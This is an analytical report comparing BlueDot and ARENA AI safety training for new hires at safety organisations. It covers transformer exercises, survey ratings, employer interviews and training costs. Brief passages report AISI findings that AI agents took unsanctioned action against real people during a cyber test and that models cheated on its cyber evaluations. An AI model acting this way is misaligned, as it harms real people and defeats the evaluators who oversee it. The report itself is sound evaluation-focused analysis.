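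A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For the text "The cat sat", the learner first writes code that turns each of the three tokens into a list of 768 numbers and adds to it a second list that represents the token's position. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, a set of notes LP began while working through the chapter alone, describes the resulting lists as a shared memory. Each layer reads the lists, does a calculation and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this memory the residual stream.

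The hardest part to write is attention, the step that lets the model use earlier words. For every token, the code calculates three shorter lists of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To work out how much "sat" should draw on "cat", it multiplies the query for "sat" by the key for "cat", number by number, adds up the results and divides by 8, the square root of 64:

score = (query · key) / √64

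Suppose the scores for "sat" are 0 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat" itself. The code raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Finally, it mixes the three tokens' values in those proportions, so "sat" carries a good deal of information about "cat". GPT-2 does 12 of these calculations in parallel in each layer, and each can learn to weight the tokens differently.

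The learner must also prevent tokens from drawing on later ones. During training, the model is given a whole passage and has to predict each next token. If "cat" could draw on "sat", the model could copy the answer instead of learning to predict it. The standard fix, called a causal mask, is to set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. This takes a line or two of code. A learner who forgets it gets no error message, and the training results look excellent. But when the model generates new text, it writes nonsense because there are no later tokens to copy.

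After attention, the code passes each token's list through a small neural network that expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back. The learner also writes a step that rescales the numbers so they don't grow too large. Finally, the code turns the last token's list into 50,257 scores, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities.

The quickest way for learners to check their work is to look at the shapes of their arrays. With eight texts of 100 tokens each, the residual stream should be an 8 × 100 × 768 array, and any other shape means a mistake. But an array can have the right shape and the wrong contents, as it does when the mask is missing. To catch such mistakes, learners load GPT-2's published weights into their own code, run the same text through both their code and a working copy of GPT-2, and compare the outputs, which should match apart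 from tiny rounding differences.

Training the smaller model offers another check. Researchers measure a model's errors by its loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8. If the loss starts far above that, or doesn't fall, something is wrong. The habit of working out what number to expect before a run is useful in almost any experiment.

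Writing a transformer from scratch resembles a common task in interpretability, although few people write one at work because they can download one. In that task, a researcher who suspects that one attention calculation is responsible for a behaviour finds the right array inside the model, changes it, runs the rest of the model and checks whether the behaviour goes away. Someone who has built every piece knows where that array is and what shape it should have. The exercise also resembles reproducing a published method and comparing the results with the original. It's easier than either task in one important way, because the new hire can check their work against GPT-2, whereas a new research question has no known answer.

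A graduate of BlueDot's course could explain why someone would run the attention experiment and what its result would mean, but probably couldn't run it unless they could already code.

### How ARENA's participants rated themselves

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last day. Participants rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table shows the average ratings from the seventh run, in January and February 2026, and the eighth, in May and June.

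| Skill | Seventh run (29 people) | Eighth run (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Finding circuits in a model | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 to 9.0 | 2.9 to 7.6 |
| Evals | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Designing an eval | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

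(For the eighth run, ARENA gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in the main text.)

Participants were more confident in specific exercises than in whole subjects. At the end of the eighth run, they rated themselves 7.6 on building a PPO agent but only 6.0 on reinforcement learning in general. The gap was even larger in interpretability. Their confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, with 16 of the 26 giving themselves full marks, yet they rated themselves well under 7 on the field as a whole. The lower ratings seem sensible, since building the model had shown them how much else there was to learn. A manager can expect a new hire to be able to do tasks like the exercises but still need help choosing which tasks to do.

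The seventh and eighth groups seem to have improved by similar amounts. In reinforcement learning, both went up by exactly three points, although the seventh group began and ended a point higher. The eighth group gained more on PPO, but it started lower and so had more room to improve. It gained less in interpretability, which fits the complaints about not finishing that week's material, but the difference is small and the groups were made up of different people.

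ARENA also asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Beginners often don't know enough to judge themselves. Someone might start at 5, learn a great deal, including how large the subject is, and still finish at 5. In the eighth run, most people thought their first ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and two people thought they had been too high. In the seventh, the three answers were about equally common. The starting ratings are therefore unreliable, with some too low and others too high.

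An employer can't use ARENA participants' self-ratings to compare two candidates, because the ratings can reflect confidence or modesty as well as skill. The seventh group rated itself higher than earlier groups in reinforcement learning and evals, both before and after the bootcamp. ARENA acknowledged that self-assessment is imperfect but wrote that this fitted its impression of a "particularly high-powered" group. When the eighth group rated itself lower at the start, ARENA suggested that its many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially aware of what they didn't know. That explanation is quite plausible, but confidence could similarly have raised the seventh group's ratings.

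ARENA wrote that the interpretability week of its seventh run had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" able to contribute to research. Participants' belief that they can find circuits is weak evidence for this claim. A better test would be to give them an unfamiliar model and see whether they can find a circuit in it.

The ratings are still some evidence of learning. ARENA got answers from everyone who finished, and only one person left the eighth run early, so the averages don't leave out many unhappy dropouts. The average rating for building a PPO agent also rose from 2.9 to 7.6 in five weeks, which would be hard to explain if people hadn't learned something about PPO from the course.

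The missing control group matters more when asking how much of the learning came from the taught programme. ARENA's exercises are public, so a new hire with five free weeks and a colleague to pair with might have improved as much by working through them. Participants guessed that studying alone would have taken them nearly twice as long, but this is another self-report. One thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. ARENA could measure the programme's contribution by taking applicants of similar ability, randomly giving half of them places and the other half paid time with the materials, and then setting everyone the same tasks. With about 30 places per run, it would need several runs to get a clear answer.

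The survey's timing also adds some doubt, because people fill it in on the last day, when the exercises are fresh and they are grateful to their teachers. An employer cares about what a new hire remembers in their third month. ARENA could repeat the questions after six months and add a short coding task.

### Do the courses test what people can do?

ARENA tests applicants' programming before admitting them, and candidates for the eighth run took a coding test and then an interview. ARENA doesn't report a similar test at the end, so the only objective measurement it publishes comes before the teaching starts. The exercises provide some evidence of skill, since learners can check whether their GPT-2 matches the original. But participants work in pairs, so a match doesn't show which partner understood the attention code.

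BlueDot gives a certificate to anyone who completes a course, but its projects have come closer to testing skill. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half the participants in an earlier version of the technical course had completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round. Of the submitted projects, 56% were rated high quality, up from 42%. If everyone who completed a project also submitted it, only about 28% of participants produced a good one, though that was up from 15% in the previous round. About a third of participants missed the eighth session.

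The technical course no longer includes a long project, so this kind of evidence now comes from the Project Sprint. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* ends with a demonstration and a set of evaluation criteria. Participants publish their write-ups, so an employer can also judge the work directly.

The closest thing to public evidence about job performance is praise from people in the field. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has called a BlueDot course "one of the best low commitment ways" to learn about AGI safety. BlueDot prints this quote on its pages for both the technical course and the Sprint, so it isn't clear which one Nanda meant. Either way, Nanda was recommending a way to learn about the subject, not claiming that graduates do better work.

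Employers can fill some of this gap themselves in an afternoon. They could give an ARENA graduate a small transformer with the causal mask missing, say only that the training results look too good, and watch how the graduate investigates. They could ask someone who has taken BlueDot's course to read a new report of a model behaving badly and write a page on what else might explain the result. If they gave the same tasks to new hires who had taken neither course, they would soon learn more about the courses' value to their own team than they can from the public figures.

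## Which parts of the job do the courses leave untaught?

Neither BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course nor ARENA teaches new hires how their employer works. Those who have taken only the BlueDot course can discuss a research agenda but may be unable to run an experiment in it, while those who have taken only ARENA can reproduce a method but may be unable to explain why it would reduce risk.

Suppose a team wants to build a probing classifier that detects when a model is lying. A BlueDot graduate would know what to question in the results but would probably get stuck on the code. An ARENA graduate might have a first version running within days but struggle to explain what good it would do. A lie detector reduces risk only if it works on the lies that matter, developers run it on the models people use, and someone acts when it detects a lie. People in the field use the term "theory of change"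 for this kind of account of how work leads to a desired result.

ARENA teaches some of this. Its evals week includes threat modelling, and its eighth run added material on AI control. But its stated aims have shifted. In 2023, one of ARENA's three goals was to help participants form their own views about different alignment agendas. That goal isn't among the four criteria it used to judge its eighth run in 2026.

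Participants in that run often said they had learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. A new hire who works through the exercises alone misses those conversations, so the gap in their knowledge of the field is probably widest when an employer assigns ARENA's materials without the taught programme.

### Explaining how research would help

Some evidence on this gap comes from the MATS research programme, where 60 scholars did research under 15 mentors in summer 2023. Halfway through, each scholar had to write a plan that set out a threat model, a theory of change and a concrete project. A staff member and seven former scholars graded the plans.

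The average grade was 74 out of 100. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and the theory of change. MATS later wrote that scholars had been "much better at writing concrete plans" than at explaining their theory of change.

Effort may explain part of the difference. Some scholars neglected the assignment because they already had funding or didn't plan to apply for the next phase, and some mentors told scholars to get on with their research instead. Someone in a hurry can easily describe their current project and skimp on the reasons for it.

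The result is also weak evidence about BlueDot's teaching. MATS had assigned these scholars Alignment 201, a course from the AI Safety Fundamentals series, but about a quarter of them attended none of the four discussions, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told scholars to give the course low priority.

The difference had almost disappeared in the next group, in winter 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the median scores for each part of the plan: 32 out of 40 for the theory of change, 32 out of 40 for the planned activities, and 15 out of 20 for the threat model. By then MATS had replaced Alignment 201 with seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing about it. It had also held workshops on theories of change and on writing the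 plan. Any of these might have helped, but the scholars were different too, and most likely so were some of the graders.

The winter scholars also rated themselves out of 10 at the start and end of the programme. Their understanding of the main organisations' research agendas rose by 1.93 points, the largest of the four gains. Their ability to form a theory of change rose by 1.25, the smallest. The ratings are subjective and the gains are close together, but the order is plausible. People can learn what each organisation is trying to do from a reading list, but they need practice to work out whether a particular project would help.

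MATS similarly expected most of the improvement to come from repeated practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or other researchers, though it also thought reading and discussion were useful. More than half of the scholars would have preferred fewer discussion sessions.

More recent evidence is limited. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, wrote in 2026 that the field needs more people who understand it deeply enough to shape its threat models, but it was advertising a fellowship for such people. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, an essay of advice for research fellows, suggests that they aim to be able to explain at least one threat model by the end of their fellowship. That would be an odd target if most fellows could do it at the start. Neither source reports any measurements, and MATS doesn't appear to have published another comparison like the 2023 one.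 That finding shows a weakness in one group of new researchers three years ago, and employers would need to check whether their own new hires share it.

### What employers say they lack

For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers at organisations that do technical research, policy work or communications. The managers said they had the most trouble finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can own and lead work independently from the start. Examples included an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system, and a policy lead who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a document to the right person. People can't build that kind of track record in a 30-hour course.

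BlueDot didn't name the organisations, and it built its example profiles by combining what several of them had said. Each organisation had fewer than 50 staff, and all four profiles include senior jobs, so the findings may not apply to junior staff or to large AI companies. BlueDot also had a conflict of interest, since it concluded that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context and recommended its own AGI Strategy course as the remedy.

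But the managers most wanted experience, which BlueDot's courses don't provide, so BlueDot had no obvious reason to exaggerate that preference. The managers were also willing to hire people with strong records in other fields. Those people may be the best candidates for a BlueDot course during onboarding, because they already have the skills and mainly lack the context.

For a broader study published by MATS Research in 2026, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organisations. Teichman presented the results as impressions rather than statistics. Few of the interviews were about governance, and MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field.

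Technical employers still valued the kind of machine learning training that bootcamps such as ARENA offer. They also wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and write code suited to how long it would be used. A script for one afternoon's experiment can be messier than code that colleagues will build on for two years. ARENA's exercises give little practice in this because they are self-contained, so a participant's bad design choice doesn't break anyone else's work.

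The hardest skill to teach was research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. ARENA's project lasts a week, and some organisations said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

AI coding tools have made good judgement more important. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Participants in ARENA's eighth run seem to have felt this gap, since agentic coding workflows (ways of handing programming work to AI agents) were among their most requested additions to the course. Until ARENA adds them, employers will have to teach new staff when to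 reject an agent's work.

Both sets of interviews were about hiring. Neither BlueDot nor MATS Research reported asking managers to compare new staff who had taken a course with those who hadn't. The interviews show which skills employers find scarce, so we have to compare those skills with the courses' contents to see what remains untaught.

### What only the employer can teach

Some safety work depends on systems that outsiders can't use. At the companies that build the most advanced models, engineers who build safety research into products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research concluded that nobody can study this work outside those companies, which often fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. Government testers also work with unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI),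 for example, has tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ARENA can teach someone how to write a test for such a model, but the employer has to explain who may run it, where the results can be stored and who may see them.

Security rules can also change suddenly. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. On 1 October it described recent changes to its evaluation security and the work still to do. Someone who joined that month needed to know the new rules on their first day, and no outside course could have covered them by then.

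A new hire must also learn what colleagues count as a good result. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model completes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, someone has to decide whether to count the attempt as a success, discard it or redesign the task. Either course can teach people to look for cheating, but colleagues need to agree on how to handle it or their results won't be comparable. Newcomers usually learn such conventions when someone reviews their work.

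The courses also don't teach an organisation's priorities. New staff can learn from BlueDot's readings why people work on evals, but only a manager can tell them that this month's report for a government department matters more than the new test a researcher is keen to build.

### How far public tools narrow the gap

For people who work on evals, part of the employer's codebase may already be public. AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and has since added a collection of more than 200 ready-made evals. According to AISI, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, dropped its internal software and now builds all its new evals on Inspect. METR has built an open-source evals platform on Inspect. Someone who learns Inspect at ARENA can therefore use that knowledge at at least three employers.

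In June 2026, AISI also released its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the systems a serious testing team needs around Inspect. It covers safe places to run untrusted code, ways to record and control the use of outside companies' models, the computers and data researchers work with, and ways to host very large open models. Teams usually build much of this from scratch and seldom document it. A new engineer who read the relevant chapters before starting would at least know what each system was for and what to ask about it.

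AISI has opened its infrastructure only "where we can", though, and the guide describes how AISI works. Another employer may have different permissions, computers and workarounds. The guide will also become outdated, and AISI calls it a snapshot that it intends to keep updating.

Some of AISI's newer tools help with judgement as well. Transect helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the full record. Optstop keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. The team still has to decide how precise is enough, which depends on how it will use the result.

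All these tools are for people who test models. They are much less useful to an interpretability researcher and almost no use to someone who writes policy briefs or runs an office.

### Three new hires

A hypothetical nonprofit with 20 staff tests AI models for dangerous abilities and briefs governments on the results. It hires a research engineer, a policy analyst and an operations manager in the same month. The table matches some of their tasks to the courses.

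| New hire | Task | Help from the courses | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Write a new eval in Inspect | ARENA gives direct practice | Which abilities to test next |
| Research engineer | Explain what risk the eval addresses | BlueDot covers the arguments; ARENA has some threat modelling | Why the team chose this risk over others |
| Research engineer | Add the eval to the shared codebase | Little beyond general coding practice | The codebase, review process and security rules |
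| Policy analyst | Summarise an AI company's safety policy for officials | BlueDot assigns such policies as readings | The house style and the officials' concerns |
| Policy analyst | Work out which official can act, and when | Background reading at most | Contacts, political timing and practice |
| Operations manager | Run payroll and contracts | None needed | The organisation's systems |
| Operations manager | Organise the hiring of a researcher | BlueDot explains what researchers in the field do | What the team wants and how it judges candidates |

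The research engineer gains the most from ARENA and could probably write a simple eval in the first week. Getting it accepted will take longer, since reviewers may ask the engineer to reuse an existing function, restrict what the tested model can access, or add a comparison that the team always includes. A small change to an existing eval would be a good first task, because the engineer would already know the tool and could focus on learning the team's habits.

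BlueDot teaches policy analysts the half of their job that concerns AI, but not the half that concerns government. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Reading can fix some of this, but knowing when to raise a proposal, or how to work with someone who opposes most of it, comes from experience and from mentors who have done it. A BlueDot course might teach an analyst from a ministry most of what they lack, but an employer would do better to pair a computer science graduate with an experienced colleague and take them to meetings.

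ARENA would be a poor use of the analyst's time, although an afternoon with the evals exercises might help them understand the results they have to explain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, reports signs of strong demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Zurek was less certain about policy jobs than about any others, because policy organisations publish little about whom they need.

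How much the operations manager needs to know about AI safety depends on the size of the organisation. Zurek suggested as a rule of thumb that almost all operations jobs at small organisations require some familiarity with AI safety, while large ones have many jobs, such as those in finance, that don't. At a 20-person nonprofit, the same manager might run payroll and design a hiring process. They can run payroll with skills from a previous job in any field, but to write a useful advert for an interpretability researcher, they need to know roughly what one does. AGI Strategy or BlueDot's six-hour operations bootcamp would be a reasonable start.

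Not everyone agrees that operations staff need so much background in AI safety. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a post about the supply of generalists, described the strong preference for hiring from within the field as tribalism and a lack of interest in outside views. An employer that spends an operations manager's first month on alignment theory might not learn what the manager knows about running an organisation.

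Zurek's review supports much of what MATS Research found, but it isn't independent confirmation. Zurek acknowledged relying heavily on material from MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, and had been in the field for only four months.

### Would taking both courses solve the problem?

BlueDot and ARENA largely teach different halves of a research engineer's job, so it generally makes sense for a new engineer to take both. The engineer could then build the lie detector and explain what it was for.

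Many ARENA participants may already have something close to this combination, because the bootcamp selects for interest in AI safety as well as technical ability. The reply is most useful to an employer whose new engineer comes from an ordinary software job and has neither.

The engineer would still have little practice in using one half to guide the other. With ten possible versions of the lie detector and time to build two, they would have to choose the two from which the team would learn most about the risk, and decide when to give up on one that wasn't working. BlueDot's Project Sprint offers some practice at this. The summer 2023 MATS scholars struggled to justify their research despite having mentors and a conceptual course, but so many skipped the course that we can't tell how much it would have helped.

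Taking both courses would be a mistake for the other two hires. ARENA expects applicants to code well in Python, and it wouldn't teach the analyst how a bill becomes law or the manager how the organisation makes decisions.

An employer could connect the two halves in the engineer's first project by asking for a short plan in the format MATS used, which covers the threat, how the research would help and what the engineer will do. In winter 2023–24, MATS gave 60 of the 100 points to the threat model and theory of change, so a plan with a flawless experiment and no good reason for it would have scored 40. After a colleague had criticised the plan, the engineer could learn the team's codebase by running the experiment in it.

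## How much work does an outside course save the employer?

An outside course can spare an employer the work of writing and teaching a curriculum, and can shorten the time a new hire spends studying. A small employer probably saves most on writing the curriculum, and it can avoid that work without sending anyone to a course, since ARENA's exercises are public. How much study time a course saves depends on how much of it the new hire needs. An engineer who needs all of ARENA might finish a month sooner by attending, but one who needs only the evals material would probably learn it faster at the office.

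### Writing and teaching the course

A coding curriculum takes a lot of work to write. In early 2026, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two, and prepared new material for the weeks on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evals. ARENA didn't report how long the writing took, but it hoped to hire a full-time content developer that year to keep the curriculum up to date. A nonprofit with 20 staff couldn't easily spare someone for that.

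An employer that borrows the exercises still has to teach them. Six people organised or taught ARENA's eighth run, which began with 27 participants. A smaller team can manage. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes how the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp's two organisers, both with other commitments, took 12 people through ARENA's material in five weeks online and then held a project week in person. One of them answered questions for three or four hours a day during the online weeks and was there from nine to five during the project week, which adds up to roughly 115 to 140 hours of teaching.

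The organisers of the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp wrote that they had "severely underestimated the workload", and they advised others to start preparing at least three months ahead. They thought the organiser who taught the course would probably have pulled out if he had known how much work it would be.

An employer training its own staff would avoid some of this work, because it wouldn't have to advertise the course, choose among 80 applicants or book accommodation. But it would still have to arrange computing. The Finnish organisers let their account run out of money during the project week, and several participants lost overnight runs and some data. The computing cost only €2,000, or about €170 per person, so the main expense for an employer would be the teacher's time.

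### How long the new hire studies

Participants in ARENA's eighth run estimated how long they would have needed to learn each of the four taught subjects on their own, and their estimates add up to 9.6 weeks on average. That compares with four weeks of teaching at the bootcamp, which lasts five weeks including a final project week.

| Subject | Weeks at ARENA | Weeks alone, seventh run's estimate | Weeks alone, eighth run's estimate |
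|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evals | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 4 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The total has been fairly steady, at 9.3 weeks in ARENA's fifth run and about 10.8 in its sixth. But each group was guessing about something it hadn't done, so the agreement doesn't make the figure much more reliable.

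The estimates for single subjects have changed more. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth run to 2.4 in the eighth, and ARENA didn't explain why. Participants in the eighth run who didn't finish that week's exercises may have been estimating the time for less material. AI models have also become better tutors, which may have lowered the estimate. The Finnish organisers noticed that their participants were already getting significant help from AI models.

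There are a few records of how long people took. *ARENA learning experience* records 42.7 hours of working through an earlier version of the exercises alone, including 16 on reinforcement learning and 8 on transformers and interpretability. That is about one working week, far less than 9.6, but the writer skipped a lot, including parts of the transformer chapter and most of a chapter on training large models. A new hire who does only the exercises that matter for the job could be similarly quick.

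ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material unsupervised, but a new hire can ask a colleague for help, such as an engineer who can explain why their loss isn't falling. Self-study at work might therefore take less time than the estimates suggest.

Even if the estimates are right, some new hires would save almost no time. An engineer who needs only evals would take 1.3 weeks to learn them alone and one week with ARENA's teachers, a saving of a day and a half. Participants felt they could have learned much of the evals material on their own.

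That engineer can't attend for just one week, though, because ARENA expects people to attend the whole programme apart from the optional first week. The next table compares the time a hire would need to study the necessary subjects on their own with the time they would have to spend at the bootcamp, including the project week.

| What the new hire needs | Weeks alone | Weeks at ARENA | Effect of attending |
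|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | 1.3 | 4 | Loses 2.7 weeks |
| Interpretability | 2.4 | 4 | Loses 1.6 weeks |
| Interpretability and evals | 3.7 | 4 | Loses 0.3 weeks |
| Interpretability and reinforcement learning | 5.7 | 4 | Saves 1.7 weeks |
| All three | 7.0 | 4 | Saves 3.0 weeks |
| All three and fundamentals | 9.6 | 5 | Saves 4.6 weeks |

ARENA therefore saves time mainly for people who need most of the course, such as a physicist moving into AI safety who hasn't yet chosen a kind of research. Most employers hire engineers for a particular team, and an engineer hired this way spends weeks of the course on other subjects. Those weeks have some value, and the project gives some practice at research, but the employer still pays for that time.

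Self-study saves time only if the new hire finishes. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region that teaches ARENA's material, asked participants to estimate their chance of completing the curriculum alone. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports an average estimate of 41.8%, with nine of the 19 respondents answering 30% or less. They were considering study on evenings and weekends alongside a job or a degree. An employee with paid hours for the exercises and a manager who regularly checks their progress should have much better odds.

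### Getting a place at ARENA

ARENA may well turn a new hire down, since it had 571 applications for about 30 places in its eighth run. ARENA mentions 30 offers in its summary but later says it selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't attend. The second figure fits better, because it leaves the 27 who started. Either way, ARENA selected only 5% or 6% of applicants. In the seventh run, it selected 34 of about 370, or 9%.

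Someone who has passed a safety organisation's interviews is probably a stronger applicant for a course than most. But if each of an employer's five new engineers had an even chance of admission, two or three would get in on average, and the chance of all five getting in would be about 3%. The employer would need another way to train the rest.

ARENA's early deadlines also make planning difficult. Applications for the eighth run closed on 8 March 2026, 11 weeks before it began on 25 May, and applicants heard the result on 15 April. Anyone who accepted a job on 9 March would have had to wait 30 weeks for the next run, which started on 5 October.

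An employer has to decide what the new hire does before the bootcamp begins. If the hire delays their first day, the employer pays no salary in the meantime but goes without their work. If the hire starts at once, they will probably have learned much of what they need by the time the bootcamp begins, and their team will lose them for a month or more in the middle of a project. The hire also needs about eight hours for the exercises ARENA sets beforehand.

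A place at ARENA is free to the employer because grantmakers pay for it. A commenter on the report of ARENA's fourth run, which had 33 participants, linked that run to a £245,895 grant from Open Philanthropy. That would be about £7,450 per person. ARENA didn't dispute the link in its reply, and said its marginal cost per participant was relatively low because it covers only travel and accommodation. Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £845,790 in 2025. If that paid for the next three runs, with about 28 people in each, the cost was roughly £10,000 per person, though some of the money may have gone on other things, such as new exercises.

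Those grants are meant to bring more people into technical AI safety. An employer that sends someone it has already hired receives a subsidy worth thousands of pounds, and an applicant without a job may miss out.

### Shorter and part-time courses

BlueDot's 30-hour technical course is much easier to fit around a job, and BlueDot tries to match participants with a group that suits their schedule. It has offered its courses monthly since 2025, so a new hire who is accepted shouldn't have to wait long for the next one.

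BlueDot supplies an expert to lead the course's six discussions, a job that a senior colleague would otherwise have to do. The course doesn't save the new hire much study time, because the discussions take 12 hours in total and someone who read the same material alone could skip them. BlueDot put the cost of its 2022 alignment course at £440 per student.

Weekend programmes are a compromise for people who need coding practice but can't leave work for five weeks. TARA's first group met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, from 9:30 to 5:00. Participants also studied for an average of three hours and 25 minutes a week between sessions. Each week covered about one day of ARENA's curriculum, so participants spent around 11 hours on material that ARENA covers in a day. The full programme takes about 140 hours.

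Even so, TARA had to leave out reinforcement learning, because the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace. Some participants asked for reinforcement learning afterwards, though an interpretability or evals team might not mind the omission.

Of the 21 people who began, 19 finished, which meant attending at least ten sessions and presenting a project. Each person paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they finished. This arrangement may have encouraged people to keep coming, but they had also chosen to give up their Saturdays, so they were probably keener than an employee whose manager had signed them up.

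TARA spent 899 Australian dollars per participant and estimated that an extra participant would have cost only 382, because the teacher's pay and other fixed costs wouldn't have changed. However, the venues were free, and the organisers were volunteers or had funding from elsewhere. TARA later added a note that the cost would have been much higher without this support.

The programme has since grown, and Kyriacos, who helped with TARA's 2025 report, announced that it had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026. Applications were due to close in January, but TARA kept them open until 1 March, two weeks before the first session, to fill nine remaining places. An employer in Sydney or Singapore could have used one of those places for someone it had just hired.

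In Montréal, people can take only the parts of ARENA they need. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* describes a programme of 14 Saturdays that began on 21 November 2026, with up to 12 places per session. Each participant plans which ARENA sections to study in a half-hour meeting with the instructor, so an evals engineer could skip reinforcement learning. Participants can start at any point and come every Saturday until they finish. The programme is free, with a refundable deposit of 300 Canadian dollars, and applicants submit a sample of code instead of taking a coding test. The programme is too new to have completion figures.

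| Option | Hours | Admission | Completion | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, taught | 160–200 | 5–6% of applicants | 26 of 27 | About £7,450–£10,000, paid by grants |
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | 30 | Selective; monthly courses | 67% attended session eight of a 2024 version | Free |
| ARENA's exercises alone | Depends on the sections | Open to anyone | 41.8% by TARA participants' own estimate | Free, apart from computing |
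| TARA, 2025 | About 140, without reinforcement learning | 21 of 46 applicants | 19 of 21 | 899 Australian dollars, paid by a funder |
| AI Safety Montréal | Up to about 170 | Code sample and interview | Not yet known | Free, with a deposit |

Weekend programmes are cheap for employers only if new hires study in their own time. Fourteen Saturdays is a lot to ask of someone who has just started a demanding job, so an employer that requires the course should give the time back during the week. It will then be paying for about 140 hours of study, not much less than for ARENA.

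### An outside course compared with an in-house one

The largest cost of a free course is the salary of the person taking it. An employer can reduce that cost by writing a shorter course that covers only what its staff need, but then it has to pay for the writing and teaching. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people the employer hires.

The yearly costs of the two options are:

outside cost = N × A × S

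in-house cost = C + (R × T) + (N × B × S)

Each year, N new hires need the course, and each costs the employer S per week. The outside course lasts A weeks, and the in-house course lasts B weeks. The in-house course costs C per year to write and update, runs R times a year, and costs T to teach each time.

The values below are assumptions, chosen for a London employer that is deciding between ARENA and a course of its own:

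- **S is £2,500.** This is a salary of £100,000 plus 30% for taxes, pension and other costs, divided by 52. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a technical job in London with pay starting at £100,000, and Jobera's *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)*, a reposted Apollo Research advert, offers £100,000 to £200,000.
- **A is five weeks**, the full length of ARENA, which is free to the employer.
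- **B is two weeks**, enough for one or two subjects.
- **C is £40,000.** This pays for ten weeks of a senior colleague's time at £4,000 a week, and is the least certain of the figures.
- **T is £4,000**, or half of a senior colleague's time for two weeks. The Finnish teacher gave a similar number of hours a day.
- **R is at least two**, because people start at different times of year, and each run has no more than ten people.

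| | 5 hires a year | 50 hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside course: new hires' time** | **£62,500** | **£625,000** |
| In-house: writing and updating | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| In-house: teaching | £8,000 | £20,000 |
| In-house: new hires' time | £25,000 | £250,000 |
| **In-house total** | **£73,000** | **£310,000** |

The outside course is £10,500 cheaper with five hires a year, but the in-house course is £315,000 cheaper with 50. The second comparison is partly hypothetical, because ARENA couldn't train that many people for one employer. Its three runs in 2026 had room for about 85 people in total, so 50 new engineers would have taken more than half the places.

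The in-house course saves three weeks of each hire's time, worth £7,500. To break even, those savings have to cover the cost of writing the course and teaching it twice:

N = (C + R × T) ÷ ((A − B) × S) = £48,000 ÷ £7,500 = 6.4

With these figures, an employer should write its own course if it expects to train seven or more people a year.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the in-house course. Suppose new hires need most of what ARENA teaches, so the employer's course takes four weeks instead of two, and takes twice as much work to write and teach. It then saves only one week per person, and the employer breaks even at 48 hires a year. A five-week in-house course would never break even, because it would save no time.

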